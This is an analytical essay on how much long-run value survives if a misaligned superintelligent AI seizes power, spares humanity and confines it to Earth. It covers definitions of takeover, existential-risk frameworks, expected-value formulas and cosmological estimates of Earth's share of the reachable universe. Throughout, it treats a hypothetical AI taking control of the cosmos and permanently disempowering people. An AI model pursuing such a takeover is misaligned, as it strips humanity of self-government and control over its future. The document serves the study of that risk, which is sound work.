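# How much of humanity's potential long-run value survives if a misaligned AI takes the cosmos and leaves humans Earth

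## The scenario and how the surviving share of value is measured

Discussions of long-term risk from artificial intelligence usually center on two outcomes, human extinction and continued human control of the future. In an intermediate outcome, called confinement here, an AI with its own goals takes power and lets humans live, but permanently keeps everything beyond Earth for itself. People may lead long and comfortable lives, and so may their descendants for as long as Earth can support them, but none will ever settle another star. Depending on the moral view, humanity has then lost almost all the value its future could have had or kept most of it.

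### What confinement involves

The scenario starts with superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the looser phrase "more capable than any human". The number of systems matters as well as their ability. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect very rapid AI progress to produce systems whose combined thinking far exceeds humanity's. If those systems are misaligned, with goals that seriously conflict with what their developers and humanity intended, they may prefer a world that they fully control.

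In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) uses "takeover" only for cases where AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. Bales then distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination is AI systems holding illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes finding food and shelter, forming relationships and doing something meaningful. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the course of civilization, whether people would have exercised it through a democracy or a single dictator. Confinement is complete disenfranchisement with almost no incapacitation. It also includes one ongoing act of domination, because the AI has to stop humans from leaving Earth, or at least from claiming anything after they leave.

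*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophy paper about which long-term dangers deserve priority, describes a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligent AI disempowers humanity, creates a future of near zero value, and chooses to conserve *Homo sapiens*, "as we have done with giant pandas". The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe, a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, although the species survives. That classification relies on the premise that the future has near zero value. Whether this is true of a future in which the AI conserves humans and takes the rest of the cosmos depends on assumptions that the description leaves unstated.

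The central claim of the online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is that humans in this scenario could have any quality of life that fairly meager resources can support. Animals on factory farms suffer as a by-product of people getting something useful out of them, the essay argues, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans. If it decided to keep them, perhaps because some weak regard for humans survived its training, it would have no motive to treat them badly. But humans would have little matter, and a given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so no mind in their territory could grow to rival the strongest AIs. In the very distant future, their small stock of resources would also limit how long individuals and civilizations could last.

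The AI might not leave humans decent lives, but assuming that it does makes it easier to measure what survives, because the remaining loss is then mostly one of scale. The rest is a loss of self-government, which comfort does not restore. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a big AI lab who expects humanity to be permanently disempowered under a hopefully benevolent AI, and who called that "not my preferred outcome" but much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even the optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination. Someone who shares that objection will rate life under confinement lower, however pleasant it is. Confinement is also less kind than the future the employee expects, because the AI only tolerates humans instead of ruling for their good.

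Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, coined the term "affectable universe" for everything that we can still causally affect, a sphere extending 16.5 billion light years from Earth. A plainer name is the "reachable universe", since it contains everything that a civilization leaving Earth now could ever reach, given the speed of light and the expansion of space. The cosmic endowment is the matter, energy and time that such a civilization could use there. The reservation is whatever part of the endowment the AI leaves to humans. Earth is the standard case, but a reservation could be as small as some computer storage or as large as a galaxy.

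Many of the beings living off the endowment would be digital minds, which run on computers and may be copies of human brains or new designs. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks AIs will probably be the vast majority of the beings humans create. Digital minds also make a lasting arrangement like confinement more plausible, because they do not age and can pass on their values by exact copying. Such an arrangement might also last because, as MacAskill argues, a defended star system would probably have ample warning of an attacker crossing light years of space.

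### The scale from 0 to 1

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill for the research institute Forethought, measures the value of futures on a scale with two fixed points. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place, has value 0. The best feasible future has value 1. This is the future humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, which the essay sets at the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes, as judged by someone much better informed than anyone is today. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. The surviving share, *f*, is the value of the confinement future on this scale.

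The proviso about successors matters because, as MacAskill points out, an AI that killed everyone would probably build a civilization of its own. If that civilization had any value, positive or negative, the outcome would not score 0 even though humans were extinct. The zero point is therefore closer to an empty cosmos than to a cosmos without humans.

A future is worth *p* if it is exactly as good as a lottery that gives a probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. A future worth 0.3, for example, is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. The best feasible future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, so the lottery's expected value is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

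Suppose someone compares guaranteed confinement with lotteries between the best feasible future and extinction. She judges a lottery with a 50% chance of the best future better than confinement, so her *f* is below 0.5. She judges a lottery with a 10% chance worse, so her *f* is above 0.1. She adjusts the odds until, at 30%, she finds the two equally good. Her *f* is therefore 0.3, meaning that confinement preserves 30% of the value humanity could have had.

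Her judgment is about which prospect is better, not what anyone may do. As Forethought notes, a person can think a gamble is more valuable than a sure thing and still think it very wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people. The method works only for moral views that rank every pair of prospects consistently, in line with the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Someone who finds confinement and the lotteries incomparable has no *f*. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that ruling such people out is "a very substantive assumption".

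Gambles also help translate intuitions into numbers, sometimes with surprising results. *Beyond Existential Risk* and *No Easy Eutopia* both describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do nearly anything that harms nobody, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. This resembles confinement but is better, since its people govern themselves and may live beyond Earth if they choose. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports the common-sense intuition that no future could be so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, would beat a guarantee of this utopia. Strong as that intuition sounds, it implies only that common-sense utopia is worth at least 0.001 on the scale.

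Even this modest figure is far larger than the one implied by a linear view, on which twice the resources, equally well used, produce twice the value. Forethought counts 20 billion galaxies in the reachable universe. An ideal society filling the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, provided nobody put the other galaxies to extremely good use. That is one 20-millionth of the common-sense minimum for a utopia the size of a solar system.

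The fraction *f* measures a future's value relative to the best feasible future, so even a value like one 20-billionth doesn't imply that people's lives are bad. Moorhouse explained in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a future can achieve a tiny fraction of the best feasible value and still be far better than the present world. Its joy and freedom would be real, and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed to date.

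### The formula for linear views

Linear views have a convenient property. At large enough scales one can cut the cosmos into parcels, value each parcel without looking at the others, and add up the results. Confinement has two parcels, the humans' and the AI's, so the surviving share is

*f* = *s*·*u* + (1 − *s*)·*q*

Here *s* is the resource share, the fraction of the cosmic endowment inside the reservation. Human efficiency, *u*, is the value humans get from each unit of their resources, relative to the best possible use. AI efficiency, *q*, is the same quantity for the AI's resources, and it can be negative if, for example, the AI fills the cosmos with suffering. The formula treats the best feasible future as one that puts the entire endowment to its best use. If the best feasible future would fall somewhat short of that, every value on the scale rises by the same factor.

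If the AI leaves humanity a whole galaxy, *s* is one 20-billionth, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹. If humans use the galaxy perfectly (*u* = 1) and the AI turns everything else into something worthless (*q* = 0), *f* is also 5 × 10⁻¹¹. If the AI's works instead have a thousandth of the value of the best use (*q* = 0.001), *f* rises to about 0.001, and the humans' own contribution is negligible. If *q* is −0.001, *f* is about −0.001, and the future is worse than an empty cosmos however well the humans live. On a linear view, *f* therefore depends almost entirely on what the AI does elsewhere, unless *q* is extremely close to zero.

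The formula also shows how much value the AI adds by sparing humanity. If the same AI had killed everyone and taken the reservation too, the future would have been worth *q*. Subtracting that from *f* leaves *s*·(*u* − *q*), which is at most *s* if *q* is zero or above. Sparing humanity matters immensely to the people spared, but on a linear view it adds only a tiny share of long-run value when the reservation is Earth.

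MacAskill therefore lists permanent disempowerment beside extinction among the catastrophes that destroy nearly all value. Later in the same series, however, he treats the long-term badness of a takeover as depending on whether the AI's civilization would be worse than the one humans would have built. That comparison requires a human baseline *h*, the expected value, on the same 0-to-1 scale, of a future in which humanity keeps control of the cosmos. MacAskill puts roughly this quantity below 0.1. While *f* compares confinement with the best humans could have made of the universe, dividing *f* by *h* (which makes sense only if *h* is positive) compares it with what they would probably have made. If *f* is 0.001 and *h* is 0.1, confinement retains 0.1% of the possible value and 1% of the value one could realistically have expected.

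Bounded views need a different formula. On these views, value approaches a ceiling, so further resources add less and less. The values of separate parcels can no longer be added independently, because the worth of one more happy planet depends on how much good already exists. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a simple version, which sums the wellbeing of everyone who ever exists and applies a function that rises and then flattens, such as the hyperbolic tangent. If the people of the reservation bring total wellbeing to 1.1 in the function's units, value is already about 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, and all the other galaxies together could add at most about 0.2. The surviving share is then about 0.8 even though *s* is minute, as long as the AI does nothing terrible with the rest of the cosmos.

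Depending on the assumptions, the surviving share ranges from about 10⁻³² to well over half, or falls below zero if the AI's use of the cosmos is bad enough. Forethought, for example, scores common-sense utopia at 0.8 on two bounded views and at 0.0001 on an unbounded one, where 0.0001 stands for some very small positive number. The scores differ even though the utopia contains the same people, equally happy, in each case. If value is linear in resources, different estimates of *s* and *u* can change the answer by many powers of ten, but most of the distance between 10⁻³² and one half comes from disagreement about how value depends on resources.

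## The astronomical waste argument and what it implies for confinement

Much of the case for thinking that confinement forfeits nearly everything comes from *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). Bostrom estimated how much good humanity forgoes by settling space later rather than sooner, while the stars' energy goes unused. The same arithmetic gives a first estimate of how much is lost if humanity never settles space because it is confined to Earth.

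### Counting the lives

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. He cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star, could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer, and simulating its surroundings in enough detail for ordinary experience would take little more. One star could therefore run 10²⁵ human minds at a time, and the supercluster could run 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in colonizing the supercluster forgoes 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

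Someone who doubts that computers can host minds would arrive at a smaller estimate. Bostrom supposes that 10¹⁰ biological humans could live around an average star, which gives 10²³ people at a time and a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second. He also mentions a much higher estimate of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, which another researcher derived from the rate at which entropy increases in the supercluster. Bostrom sets it aside because it assumes that a civilization could put all the lost entropy to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing.

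The argument also depends on the moral premises that the lives are worth living and that value adds up across people, so a happy person counts for the same however many others exist. Value also must not shrink merely because it lies in the future. Bostrom points out that non-utilitarians who value friendship, character or beauty can accept these premises too. The loss stays large even if one part of the good, such as diversity, levels off, as long as another significant part grows with the number of lives.

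Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian's first priority should be safety, not speed, even though settling the supercluster one second earlier would add 10²⁹ lives. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could hasten or delay settlement by only years or decades, so the risk that settlement never happens matters more. If the supercluster stays usable for one billion years, or ten million centuries, 10⁴⁵ digital lives are at stake, and raising the probability of settlement by one percentage point adds 10⁴³ expected lives. A year of delay loses 10³⁶ lives, so one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay. Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because galaxies last longer than a billion years. The ratio is the same for biological humans, because the number of lives per star cancels out.

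### A delay that never ends

The meaning of "astronomical waste" has changed since 2003. According to the *Astronomical waste* entry in the EA Forum's wiki, which effective altruists maintain, Bostrom coined the phrase for the value lost when expansion is delayed, but later writers often use it for the value lost when expansion fails or is flawed.

These losses differ enormously in size. According to the entry, the universe is about 10 billion years old, so natural processes probably destroy no more than about one part in 10 billion of its potential each year, which seems to match observations. A decade of delay then loses about a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade reduces expected value by a thousandth, which is a million times as much.

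Confinement counts as a failure to colonize space rather than a delay, because the AI stops humans from ever starting and no later effort can make up the loss. Even if it left them the whole solar system, they would have one of the 10¹³ stars that Bostrom counts in the supercluster. They would keep about 10⁻¹³ of the potential lives, whether those lives are digital or biological. The supercluster is a small part of the reachable universe, so the true share is even smaller.

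Confinement differs from the failure Bostrom had in mind, in which nobody uses the stars. Because the AI uses them under confinement, his count of lost lives translates into an equal loss of value only if *q*, the AI's efficiency, is close to zero.

Waiting in order to avoid confinement would also lose far less than confinement itself. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov compares getting a sliver of the cosmos from AIs within 10 years with waiting perhaps 1,000 years and getting much more. Nesov counts about 4 billion reachable galaxies and estimates in the comments that one more moves out of reach every few years. A thousand-year wait would then lose a few hundred galaxies, roughly one ten-millionth of the total. The forum's rate of one part in 10 billion per year gives the same answer. On a linear view, waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of keeping the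 cosmos by more than about one in ten million.

Other disasters might happen during the wait. Nesov answers that humans cause almost all the existential risks on that timescale, and that a world able to sustain such a long pause could probably control those too. This seems plausible but far from certain, since agreeing not to build one technology is a different task from policing many. Still, a threshold of one in ten million leaves a lot of room for error.

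People alive now would gain nothing from a thousand-year wait unless medicine kept them alive to the end of it. This matters on what Bostrom calls a person-affecting view, which holds that people's obligations are mainly to those who exist or will exist, not to those who merely could have existed. On this view, the 10³⁸ missing lives are no loss to anyone. Extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, by perhaps 40 years on average. Confinement on comfortable terms wouldn't shorten those lives, and existing people would lose only the chance to use the stars themselves, if they could live long enough.

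Bostrom is unsure how much that chance is worth. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means, which suggests that extra wealth soon stops helping. But future people might spend resources on larger minds and billions of years of subjective life, and Bostrom sees no clear reason why the benefits of these would diminish sharply. If they do, confinement could be close to the best outcome for everyone now alive, but it would still lose nearly all the value that a total utilitarian counts.

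### Existential catastrophe without extinction

The 2003 paper defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova 2026) follows Ord and explicitly includes catastrophes that leave people alive.

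The two wordings can give different verdicts on confinement, because a misaligned AI is also intelligent and comes from Earth. If its civilization were splendid, Earth-originating intelligence would arguably have fulfilled its potential, even though the human part of it had not. To call confinement a loss of potential under Bostrom's wording, one must also judge that the AI makes poor use of what it took.

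A decade later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is human extinction. The other three are defined in terms of technological maturity, meaning something close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realization, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

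Confinement fits Bostrom's category of flawed realization better than stagnation. It looks like stagnation to the people left on Earth, who will never control more than a tiny part of nature. But Bostrom's examples of stagnation are civilizations that collapse or stop advancing, and here an AI that humans built develops technology fully. One of his examples of flawed realization is similar to this case. In it, machines replace biological intelligence but have no conscious experience, so a technically brilliant civilization contains nobody who can enjoy it.

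Confinement is certainly irremediable. Bostrom calls a flaw dismal when it allows only a small part of the possible value to be realized, so whether confinement is dismal depends on *f*. It clearly is if *f* is 5 × 10⁻¹¹, but not on a bounded view that puts *f* at 0.8, in which case it isn't an existential catastrophe either. Calling confinement an existential catastrophe already assumes that the surviving share is small, so the label can't be evidence that it is.

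Several writers do call such outcomes existential catastrophes. MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk*, hold that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. Their examples include an AI that conserves humans like giant pandas, a permanent totalitarian world regime, and an evolutionary process that erodes everything of value. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that an AI takeover need not kill everyone to be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would have permanently given up control of its future, though he allows that with luck the result might be decent. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the term even to a gradual loss of human influence in which no AI seizes power.

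In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov (2025) describes existential risk as "disempowerment or worse" and complains that the word "doom" blurs the line between disempowerment and extinction. For Nesov, a eutopia, or good future, would let humans become far more capable if they wished, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". Confinement imposes such a ceiling. Nesov notes that many people already feel both powerless and content, and so see little difference between disempowerment and eutopia. Warnings about extinction won't move them if they expect the AI to spare humanity.

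Nesov considers confinement the most likely outcome. In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov gives humanity perhaps a 2% chance of securing a significant part of the cosmos, a 20% chance of extinction, and about a 1% chance of a future warped against what people would have wanted. That leaves more than a 75% chance of permanent disempowerment on tolerable terms. These are one person's guesses, but anyone who roughly shares them should care a good deal whether confinement is worth almost nothing or almost everything.

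### Maxipok, and futures between the extremes

Bostrom turned his conclusion into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people pursuing the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If confinement is an existential catastrophe, then under Maxipok an AI that spares humanity but confines it to Earth is as much a failure as one that kills everyone.

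Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance that a misaligned AI takes over and kills everyone, and that a future without a takeover is worth 1. A prevention project would cut the chance of takeover to 19%, for an expected gain of 0.01. A mercy project would leave the chance at 20% but ensure that the AI confined people instead of killing them, for an expected gain of 0.2 × *f* if the AI's own works are worth nothing. Maxipok favors prevention whatever *f* is, while expected value favors mercy once *f* exceeds 0.05. The expected gain from prevention is a billion times larger if *f* is 5 × 10⁻¹¹, but the gain from mercy is 16 times larger if *f* is 0.8.

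MacAskill and Assadi reject Maxipok because they doubt an assumption behind it, which they call Dichotomy. It holds that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some very high value, and that nothing people do can produce an outcome in between. Bostrom himself had warned that the concept of existential risk becomes less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are. To show what Maxipok misses, MacAskill and Assadi split the benefit of an action *x*, compared with a baseline *b* of doing nothing useful, into two parts:

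benefit = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b)·*K*_b + *P*ₓ·(*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

*P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The left-hand term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand term is the gain from making a future without catastrophe better. In one example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control that lowers the value of civilization by 5% at all later times. With *K*_b set at 1, the government would add 0.01 through safety and subtract 0.05 through lower quality, a net loss of 0.04, yet under maxipok, creating it would still be the right choice.

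Even this formula omits efforts to improve how a catastrophe such as confinement turns out. It uses the value of a catastrophe as its baseline and treats that value as fixed. But people might be able to change it, for example by making it more likely that a misaligned AI leaves humans a larger reservation or does something worthwhile with the rest of the cosmos. The formula would need a separate term for such efforts.

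In defense of Dichotomy, Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would gradually approach the best possible course. Humans confined to Earth could not do this however wise they became, because they would control nothing beyond it. The AI would have to converge on that course instead. MacAskill and Assadi reply to Bostrom that an immortal human dictator might discover what is valuable and not care, or might arrange never to find out. Their reply also applies readily to the AI. They consider defenses of Dichotomy based on a ceiling to value and on the superiority of the very best uses of resources, and find neither adequate.

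Their broader objection is that different groups may end up with different parts of space. If some use their galaxies very well and others produce little of value, the future as a whole could score anywhere from nearly 0 to 1. Confinement is a very uneven division of this kind. If an AI left humans a tenth of the galaxies and they used them perfectly, the future would score about 0.1 or more on a linear view, provided the AI did no harm with the rest. That score would fall in neither of the clusters Dichotomy predicts.

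Despite the objection, confinement to Earth still scores almost exactly 0 on a linear view if the AI makes nothing of value. But the objection does mean that we can't determine the surviving share of value from an outcome's category alone. MacAskill and Assadi also discuss the narrower rule of maximizing the probability that human-originating civilization survives. Confinement isn't a failure by that standard, and neither is an AI takeover that kills every human, because the AI's civilization would still have originated with humans.

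### Whether a vast future would last

Bostrom's argument gives great weight to a future lasting billions of years, and the philosopher David Thorstad objects that humanity would have to survive a great many dangers to have one. His paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) examines a case from Bostrom's 2013 paper that resembles confinement. A billion people remain on Earth for a billion years and live 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Bostrom infers that cutting existential risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth at least 10⁸ lives. But to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving those ten million centuries, humanity would need to bring the risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20% for this century.

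Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* develops the point using Ord's simple model, in which every century has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century. Eliminating only this century's risk adds just one century's worth, because the same risk returns in the next. On these assumptions, the gain doesn't depend on how much value the cosmos could eventually hold.

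They return if humanity is living through a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth as much as 160 centuries like the present one. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly perish before reaching safety. Thorstad argues that neither growing wisdom nor growing wealth gives us good reason to expect risk to fall so soon and so steeply.

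The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that the fall in risk need not be likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is attainable, perhaps through very advanced AI, and a 10% chance that humanity would survive to attain it after escaping one disaster. Together, these odds reduce the value of preventing that disaster by a factor of 100, which is small for a future that might hold 10⁵² happy people. Thorstad has conceded that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would, on many assumptions, be enough to give astronomical value.

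Thorstad (2025), in *The nontrivial probability gambit*, answers that nobody can assume such probabilities without argument. Under the hypothesis, risk is very high now, will drop by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. He sees no obvious reason to give the combination of these claims a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the people Thorstad criticizes, responded that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that showing a hypothesis is unproven does not make its probability negligible. He is right about the logic, and what remains in dispute is how probable the hypothesis is.

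Those who argue that humanity could have a long future have the stronger position here, because the confinement scenario presupposes superintelligence. *High risk, low reward* explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage the risks. Under confinement such an entity exists, and it could protect humans on Earth for as long as the planet remains habitable. An aligned superintelligence could presumably protect a cosmos under human control just as well.

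Someone who doubts that should lower the human baseline *h* but leave *f* unchanged, because the best feasible future is by definition one in which things go exceptionally well. The reduction in *h* could be drastic. If self-governing humans kept facing a 20% risk every century, they could expect to last about four more centuries, while people confined and protected by an AI might outlive them by hundreds of millions of years.

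## Earth's fraction of the reachable universe

On a linear view, people confined to Earth can add at most *s*, their fraction of the cosmic endowment, to the surviving share of value. Astronomers know the numerator very precisely, because they have measured Earth's mass and the sunlight it receives. The denominator depends on how space expands, how fast spacecraft can travel and whether other civilizations exist. The usual estimate of *s*, about 10⁻³², follows from one set of assumptions and is probably too low, but no plausible correction would make it large.

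### The limit on travel

The distances between far-off galaxies are growing at an accelerating rate, so a traveler could never reach some of them, even with unlimited time. Cosmologists track this expansion with the scale factor *a*(*t*), the size of space at time *t* relative to today. It equals 1 now and will equal 2 when these distances have doubled. Gravity holds each galaxy and each small group of galaxies together, so only the gaps between groups grow.

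A light ray always covers one light year per year. But when *a* is 2, that is only half a light year on a map drawn at today's scale. The total map distance that light leaving Earth now can ever cover is therefore

*R*ₘₐₓ = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*), taken from today to the infinite future,

where *c* is the speed of light. If *a* grew slowly, this sum would increase forever. Under the standard cosmological model, however, distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years, so in each such period light gets only half as far across the map as in the period before. If that pattern had already set in, light would cover about 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion and 2.2 billion after that, and would never pass a total of about 17 billion. Space is currently expanding somewhat faster than this, and Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to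 communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, puts the total at about 16.6 billion light years. Ord's figure of 16.5 billion comes from almost identical inputs.

Cosmologists call this boundary an event horizon. According to Davis's *The Expanding Universe* (2026), a chapter in an encyclopedia of astrophysics, it exists only in a universe whose expansion accelerates. Some galaxies inside it are already receding faster than light, but light can still reach them because the space behind a light ray also expands and carries the ray along. Even so, fewer than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe today are reachable from Earth.

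Spacecraft will be slower than light. Ord shows that a craft maintaining a constant fraction of light speed can reach that same fraction of the distance light could reach. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a civilization travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter. Below about 0.2% of light speed, it could not escape the Milky Way.

### Counting galaxies and stars

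Ord starts from an estimate from astronomy of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years. This gives about 17.5 billion galaxies inside the limit, which he rounds to 20 billion because the number of small, faint galaxies is so uncertain.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated smaller numbers for probes that coast after launch. The expansion of space gradually slows these probes relative to the galaxies they pass. Probes launched at 50% of light speed can reach 116 million galaxies, compared with 762 million at 80% and about 4.1 billion at 99%.

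Two factors explain most of the gap between 4.1 and 20 billion. Even at 99% of light speed, a coasting probe gets only about 13.3 billion light years away, which cuts the volume nearly in half. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only "bright" galaxies, which are about half as numerous per unit of volume as the galaxies in Ord's estimate. Coasting reduces the volume much more at lower speeds. A probe that launches at half the speed of light and then coasts gets about 4 billion light years away. If it held that speed, it would get 8 billion light years away, so coasting loses seven eighths of the volume. A civilization could avoid most of that loss by stopping at galaxies along the way and launching again at full speed.

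Bostrom counted stars instead. *Superintelligence* (2014), excerpted online as *How big is the cosmic endowment*, gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ reachable stars at 50% of light speed and 2 × 10²⁰ at 99%. These figures agree with Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts if an average galaxy has about 50 billion stars. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives 4 × 10²⁰ stars, and an EA Forum wiki entry by Pablo (2022) cites a later estimate by Bostrom of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. Ord's range is higher, from 10²¹ to 10²³. Its midpoint of 10²² is 50 times Bostrom's 2 × 10²⁰ because Ord has five times as many galaxies and ten times as many stars in each.

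Two other totals suggest that the lower counts are closer to the truth. Ord's own estimate of all the starlight in the reachable universe is 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, the output of about 10²⁰ Suns. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) gives the mass of the stars that probes could reach at 99% of light speed as 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms, which is also about 10²⁰ Suns. Since the average star has roughly half the Sun's mass, that makes about 2 × 10²⁰ stars, which is Bostrom's number. Treating the commonly cited 10²² stars as copies of the Sun therefore probably overstates the endowment a hundredfold.

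These counts matter only if the probes can be launched, and Armstrong and Sandberg argue that launching them would take relatively little energy. They imagine a 30-gram self-copying machine that lands on an asteroid and builds whatever it needs there. To power the launches, robots take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each new collector supplies energy for digging up more of the planet, so the swarm grows exponentially and the work takes 31 years. The swarm could then send two fusion-powered probes to each of 762 million galaxies using six hours of the Sun's output. With 500-tonne machines instead of 30-gram ones, the same launch would need 11,400 years of output, which is still very short compared with the travel time. The engineering is speculative, but even if the energy estimate were a thousand times too low, a superintelligence that wanted the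 cosmos could still launch the probes.

The AI would lose little by waiting. The radius of the reachable universe shrinks by about one light year per year, and Ord calculates that this removes one part in five billion of the volume annually, or about three galaxies. The loss reaches 0.02% after a million years, 2% after 100 million, 20% after a billion and 80% after ten billion. In roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, the Milky Way's cluster, will remain within reach. Ord's annual rate is twice the EA Forum wiki's, but even at his rate a thousand-year pause in AI development would lose only about one five-millionth of the endowment. When the AI sets out therefore has practically no effect on *s*.

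### Earth's share by light and by mass

Earth, a disc of radius *r* = 6.4 × 10⁶ meters as seen from the Sun, is *d* = 1.5 × 10¹¹ meters away. It receives π*r*²/(4π*d*²) of the Sun's light, or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the same figure as in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Dividing this by 10²² stars gives 4.5 × 10⁻³², which is where the "about 10⁻³²" at the bottom of the range of answers comes from. Earth's share is several thousand times larger if measured by mass instead of sunlight, because Earth has 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's mass.

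The table gives *s* for three reservations, first assuming the common figure of 10²² stars like the Sun and then the more realistic total of 10²⁰ Suns.

| What humans keep | Measured by | *s* with 10²² Suns | *s* with 10²⁰ Suns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Sunlight received | 5 × 10⁻³² | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Earth for a billion years | Sunlight, against all the light the stars will ever give off | 5 × 10⁻³³ | 5 × 10⁻³¹ |
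| Earth | Mass, against the mass of stars | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Solar system | Starlight or stellar mass | 10⁻²² | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Milky Way | One galaxy in 20 billion (left), starlight (right) | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The Milky Way's share of the reachable universe is larger when measured by starlight than by number of galaxies, because it is far brighter than the average galaxy. Whether to measure Earth's share by light or by mass depends on what its inhabitants do. People who live on crops need sunlight. A civilization of digital minds could also build computers from rock and metal, and for that purpose a planet's mass matters more than how much sunlight it intercepts.

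Earth's share also depends on which kinds of matter are usable. Sandberg and colleagues put all the matter within range of their fastest probes at 2.3 × 10⁵² kilograms, of which Earth makes up 3 × 10⁻²⁸. But Ord points out that 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that collecting it may be hopeless. If only planets, asteroids and other solid bodies are usable, the total falls to 2.7 × 10⁴⁷ kilograms and Earth's share rises to 2 × 10⁻²³. What counts as usable therefore changes Earth's share by mass by about five orders of magnitude, more than any disagreement about the number of stars does.

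### Adding time

The figures for sunlight compare the energy Earth receives with the energy available in the universe at a single moment, but Earth's supply will be usable for far less time. Earth has perhaps another billion years before the brightening Sun makes it uninhabitable. The smallest red dwarfs will burn for trillions of years, and new stars will keep forming for at least a trillion.

Accounting for how long stars shine lowers *s* by a factor of about ten, not a thousand or more, because long-lived stars are faint. Sandberg and colleagues take a star's lifetime output to be proportional to its mass, at about ten billion years of the Sun's present output per solar mass. Stars with a total mass of 10²⁰ Suns will therefore emit 10³⁰ "Sun-years" of light, where one Sun-year is what the Sun emits in a year. Earth will catch about half a Sun-year (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁹) before it becomes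 uninhabitable, so its share is about 5 × 10⁻³¹.

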